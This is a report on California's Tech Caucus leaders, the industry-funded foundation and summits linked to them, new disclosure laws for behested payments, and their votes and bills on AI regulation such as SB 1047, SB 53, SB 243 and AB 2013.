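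Low had by then resumed reporting some donors. For 2021 he listed payments to the Foundation from Facebook, Airbnb, the solar company SunPower and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The Foundation's income fell to about $32,000 in 2023, according to LucidoData's *Foundation for Californias Technology*, which draws on the Foundation's tax filings. It rose to $270,500 in 2024, Low's last year in office, according to GiveRadar's *Foundation for Californias Technology and Innovation Economy*.

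Three months after Low's fine, the Foundation held its seventh summit on July 10 and 11, 2025, at the same Napa resort. Jacqui Irwin and Patrick Ahrens by then led the Tech Caucus, which *Welcome to the 2025 Technology & Policy Summit* (2025) described as a partner in hosting the event. The summit's website profiled more than two dozen legislators.

AI had become a central subject. One panel dealt with automated decision systems, software that makes or shapes decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending. The Legislature was then considering bills on such systems. The moderator came from the Business Software Alliance, the trade association whose advice on AI bias Low had once recommended. Three of the four panellists worked for companies that sell business software, Salesforce, Workday and Adobe, and the other worked for JPMorgan Chase, which buys it. Nobody on the panel represented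 job applicants, borrowers or others subject to these systems' decisions.

A Meta executive moderated another panel, on open-source AI, meaning systems that outsiders can download and adapt. Meta had released its own Llama models this way. The panellists came from a state university, a cancer hospital and a national laboratory, so legislators heard from users as well as a developer. But the programme described the panel as a discussion of how open-source AI drives innovation and economic growth, and mentioned no risks. Caucus members had also received a briefing on open-source AI that May.

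Irwin and Ahrens appeared on stage with Waymo's head of state and local policy and discussed the company's plans and how the Legislature should help the driverless car industry grow. Hearing from Waymo is a reasonable way to learn about driverless cars, but it would be more educational if the same session included someone with a different view, such as a taxi driver or an independent safety researcher.

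The Foundation for California's Technology and Innovation Economy mentioned no prices in its welcome to guests, so it is unclear whether the companies paid for their places on stage as the 2020 and 2022 invitations had proposed. It announced a new scholarship fund for students in the districts of "our attending legislators". The fund would benefit the students and also give the legislators good news for their constituents in return for attending.

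The public may never learn who paid for the 2025 summit. Federal law lets charities keep their donors' names private, and California requires disclosure only when an official was involved in the request. Irwin and Ahrens would have had to report only the donations of $5,000 or more that they sought for the Foundation. It is also unclear whether the Foundation held another summit in 2026, since it has not promoted one widely.

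### New reporting rules

The Legislature has since changed the rules on behested payments but has not limited their size. According to CalMatters, under *SB 760* (2025) officials no longer have to report most payments that result from a public appeal, such as a television interview or an online post. The exemption does not apply if the official knows that a relative or staff member holds a position at the nonprofit, so Low could not have used it for the Foundation while Frisby was its treasurer.

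A second law, AB 775, passed both houses with no votes against it. Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Nakano (2026) explains in *Legislative Update* that state officials will file their reports online directly with the FPPC, instead of through their own agency. They will also have more time, because the 30 days will run from the end of the quarter in which a donor reaches $5,000. Under that timetable, the report of Apple's November 2018 payment would have been due by the end of January 2019, and Low would still have filed it more than 15 months late.

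The law also codifies an existing FPPC rule requiring officials to disclose their own, their relatives' and their staff's ties to a nonprofit that receives the money. A report on a payment to the Foundation would have had to mention Frisby's position there. Officials must also list certain decisions before their agency that involve the donor, such as a contract or licence, but CalMatters' *AB 775* (2026) shows that this requirement excludes general legislation. If an AI company gave $50,000 to a legislator's nonprofit while the Legislature was considering a bill to regulate the whole industry, the legislator would have to report the payment but not the bill.

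## How the caucus's leaders have voted and legislated on AI

The records of the Tech Caucus's leaders do not fully support either view of the caucus. Low and Irwin both voted against the AI bill that technology companies fought hardest in 2024. But Irwin wrote a law that requires AI developers to describe their training data, and in 2025 she and Ahrens supported several bills that trade groups opposed.

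The caucus can designate bills as priorities, but it has no vote, and its members are free to vote as they like. The roll calls therefore record the votes of Low, Irwin and Ahrens as individual legislators, not a caucus position, even when both co-chairs voted the same way.

### Five contested votes

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records both 2024 votes in the table, held on August 28. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) covers SB 53 and AB 325, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) covers the chatbot bill. All five are final Assembly votes. Ahrens succeeded Low, so they never voted on the same bill.

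| Bill | Subject | Technology and business groups | Low | Irwin | Ahrens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety duties for the largest AI models | Mostly opposed | No | No | Not in office | 48–16 |
| AB 2655 (2024) | Election deepfakes on large platforms | Opposed | Yes | Yes | Not in office | 59–8 |
| SB 53 (2025) | Transparency about the largest models | Mostly opposed | Not in office | Yes | Yes | 59–7 |
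| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Opposed | Not in office | Yes | Yes | 59–1 |
| AB 325 (2025) | Pricing algorithms | Opposed | Not in office | Yes | Yes | 54–18 |

Low and Irwin also supported SB 942, Becker's law on labelling AI content, and AB 2355, Carrillo's law on AI in campaign advertisements. Nobody voted against either bill, so those votes do little to distinguish the co-chairs from their colleagues.

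### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to stop AI from contributing to disasters such as a biological attack. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack. The attorney general could have sued violators.

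OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, supported it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Low and Irwin were among seven Democrats who voted no, along with nine Republicans, while 46 Democrats voted yes. Another seven Democrats who had answered the roll call that morning did not vote on the bill, according to the California State Assembly. Abstaining would have hurt the bill as much as voting no, but Low and Irwin put their opposition on the record.

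Local employers may have influenced Low, whose district included Cupertino, where Apple has its headquarters. But other Silicon Valley Democrats voted for the bill, including Ash Kalra, Alex Lee and Marc Berman, whose district includes Google's home city of Mountain View. Irwin represents a district in Southern California.

A legislator could reasonably have supported or opposed the bill, and there were also serious arguments against it that had nothing to do with protecting companies' profits. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would hurt academic research and open-source AI. Governor Newsom vetoed it partly because it singled out models by their size and cost, while a smaller model used in a hospital or a power station might be more dangerous. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the most powerful systems needed safeguards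 before anyone knew exactly how people would use them.

On the same day, Low and Irwin voted for AB 2655, Berman's bill on election deepfakes. Both had supported it when it first passed the Assembly by 56 votes to 1 that May, according to FastDemocracy's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). Trade groups objected that platforms cannot reliably tell which content AI has altered. The two co-chairs were thus willing to regulate some of the companies that opposed SB 1047, although AB 2655 imposed much narrower duties.

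Irwin also presented SB 892 to the Assembly that day for its author, Senator Steve Padilla. The bill dealt with the risks of automated systems that state agencies buy, and it passed 75–0. Rules for government buyers fit the caucus's original interest in improving the state's own use of technology and put less pressure on AI companies than rules for all their products would.

### Transparency instead of safety requirements

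After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a group of experts to propose a better way to regulate the most powerful models. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations to shape SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

SB 53 makes the largest AI developers disclose their safety protocols and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious risks. It leaves out several of SB 1047's testing and safety requirements (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*).

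SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a new AI model if there remained an unreasonable risk of it helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. SB 53 requires the company to publish its approach to such risks and report certain incidents, but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

That difference could explain why Irwin opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53. Twelve of the 16 members who voted against SB 1047 were still in the Assembly in September 2025. Of those 12, Irwin and four others voted for SB 53, two voted against it and five did not vote. Her change of position was therefore part of a wider shift towards a weaker bill. Ahrens and most other Democrats also voted for SB 53.

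Trade groups still opposed SB 53, but Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Irwin and Ahrens's yes votes show that they would accept some regulation of leading AI companies that the companies' trade groups oppose, but not whether either would support mandatory safety limits on the most powerful models.

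### Chatbots and pricing software

SB 243, by Padilla, regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When an operator knows a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or suggestions.

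Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A teenager who suffers distress but has no medical bills could therefore still recover money. Low's deepfake bill, AB 3050, offered a weaker remedy because it would have let victims recover only the losses they could prove.

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that several provisions would restrict free speech. Irwin and Ahrens voted against the position of the technology industry's main trade groups.

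They voted on the bill after it had already been amended somewhat in the industry's favor. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that Assembly amendments had "significantly" narrowed the bill, exempted certain products and removed a requirement for outside audits. These concessions made the final text easier to vote for than the original. A count of yes and no votes does not show them, whoever was responsible for them.

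The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The Legislature returned to audits later that year with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10 and which requires independent child safety audits for chatbot operators, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). SB 1119 also lets children and parents sue if a violation causes actual harm.

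AB 325 restricts the use of common pricing algorithms, software that several competitors can use to set or recommend prices. If ten landlords in a city follow recommendations from the same program, rents might rise even if the landlords never speak to one another. The law bans using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade and bans coercing a business into adopting the recommended price.

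Irwin and Ahrens supported AB 325, siding with their party against business groups. All 18 votes against the bill came from Republicans, so party loyalty is at least as plausible an explanation for the two Democrats' support as any particular view of technology.

### Why the votes do not settle the argument about access

The vote on SB 1047 is the critics' strongest evidence, because Low and Irwin broke with most of their party on a bill that mattered a great deal to leading AI companies. The other four votes in the table are evidence against the critics. If private meetings guaranteed the companies the result they wanted, the caucus's leaders should have voted with them more often.

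But those four bills all passed comfortably. A legislator who wanted to help the industry could have pushed for amendments that weakened a bill and then voted for it, knowing that a no vote would not stop it. The votes are better evidence of what Irwin and Ahrens would publicly support than of what they asked for in private.

The cause of a particular vote is even harder to establish. Low was arguing for a partnership with technology companies by 2015, two years before his associates created the Foundation. Donors may have influenced him, but they may also have supported him because he already agreed with them. Irwin's cybersecurity background, the summits, her constituents or colleagues she trusted could have shaped her views on AI.

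A good test would compare legislators' votes before and after attending a summit with the votes of similar members who never went. It would also need to track amendments and bills that members abandoned. The secrecy around the 2022 summit would make that comparison hard for outsiders.

SB 274 would have required the deletion of data from automated licence plate readers after 60 days. It passed in September 2025 with exactly the 41 votes it needed. Irwin voted no, and Ahrens did not vote, although he voted on other bills around the same time. Newsom later vetoed the bill because he feared it would impede investigations into cases such as missing persons, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji. Irwin might have had the same concern, so her vote alone is not a sign that a technology company persuaded her.

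### Irwin's own AI laws

Irwin's most important AI law, AB 2013, passed in 2024 while she and Low led the caucus. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems available to Californians that were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022.

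The summary must cover matters such as:

- where the data came from or who owns it;
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

A novelist could use the summary to find out whether a developer had trained its model on copyrighted books, but she might not learn whether her own were among them. Irwin's law requires only a "high-level" description, which leaves companies considerable room to decide how much to reveal. It also sets no specific penalty for companies that publish too little.

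Musk's company xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The lawsuit suggests that the caucus's leaders don't write only rules the industry wants, since at least one large developer considered Irwin's law harmful enough to fight in court.

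In 2025, Irwin followed AB 2013 with AB 979, which requires the state's cybersecurity centre to write a playbook for sharing information about AI-related security threats. AB 979 relies more on cooperation with companies than AB 2013 does, and continues Irwin's long-standing work on cybersecurity.

### Automated decisions about workers and consumers

Irwin's position on automated decision systems was closer to the industry's. In February 2025, she and other legislators wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's main consumer privacy law. The agency was drafting rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about people. The legislators urged it to narrow the rules and argued that it was exceeding its authority by trying to regulate AI.

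The agency did narrow its rules. The final version applies to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so it may not cover software that only advises a manager. Business groups and Newsom had also pressed for changes, so the result can't be credited to Irwin's letter alone.

Irwin had wanted to limit the agency's rules, and in October 2025 Newsom cited the narrower version as a reason to veto SB 7, a bill on the same subject. The bill would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and banned them from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji report that Newsom called the notice requirements "unfocused" and said legislators should first see how well the new rules worked.

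AB 1018, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have regulated automated decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other matters. It would have required developers to test their systems and given people a way to challenge the results. Business groups opposed it. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that September.

Legislators tried again on workplace decisions in 2026 with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that employers would struggle to comply with the bill's broad definitions and undefined standards. Newsom signed it on September 30, according to WilmerHale.

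The law bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If a warehouse's software rates a packer as too slow, the company cannot fire her on that score alone. If it relies mainly on the score, a human must corroborate it. The company must then tell her about the system when it tells her the decision and, if she asks, describe the data it used. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) point out in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other American state had banned sole reliance on such systems for these decisions.

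Vendors such as Workday and Salesforce had discussed these systems with legislators at the Foundation's summit in July 2025. The companies had a chance to make their case there, but the Legislature still passed both SB 7 and SB 947.

### The federal moratorium

Irwin and Ahrens took a very different side in May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Many technology companies supported a ban because they did not want to follow different rules in every state. The two co-chairs joined 33 other California legislators in signing a letter against it. Three of the signatories were Republicans. *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, reproduces part of the letter.

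They called the ban "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional". They were especially worried about losing the power to deal with AI-made sexual images of children and chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with them. They also cited a Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot order states to refrain from passing laws. But they accepted that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable and said they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI.

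The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the budget bill. The letter was a small part of a national campaign, so it probably had little effect on the result, but it is good evidence that Irwin and Ahrens did not want the industry to escape state regulation altogether.

Irwin's two letters are consistent in that both would leave the main decisions on AI to legislators like herself. In one she opposed a state agency that wanted to regulate AI without clear permission from the Legislature, and in the other she opposed a Congress that wanted to stop the Legislature from regulating it. This is a defensible view of democratic lawmaking, but leaving those decisions to legislators also makes companies' private access to them more valuable.
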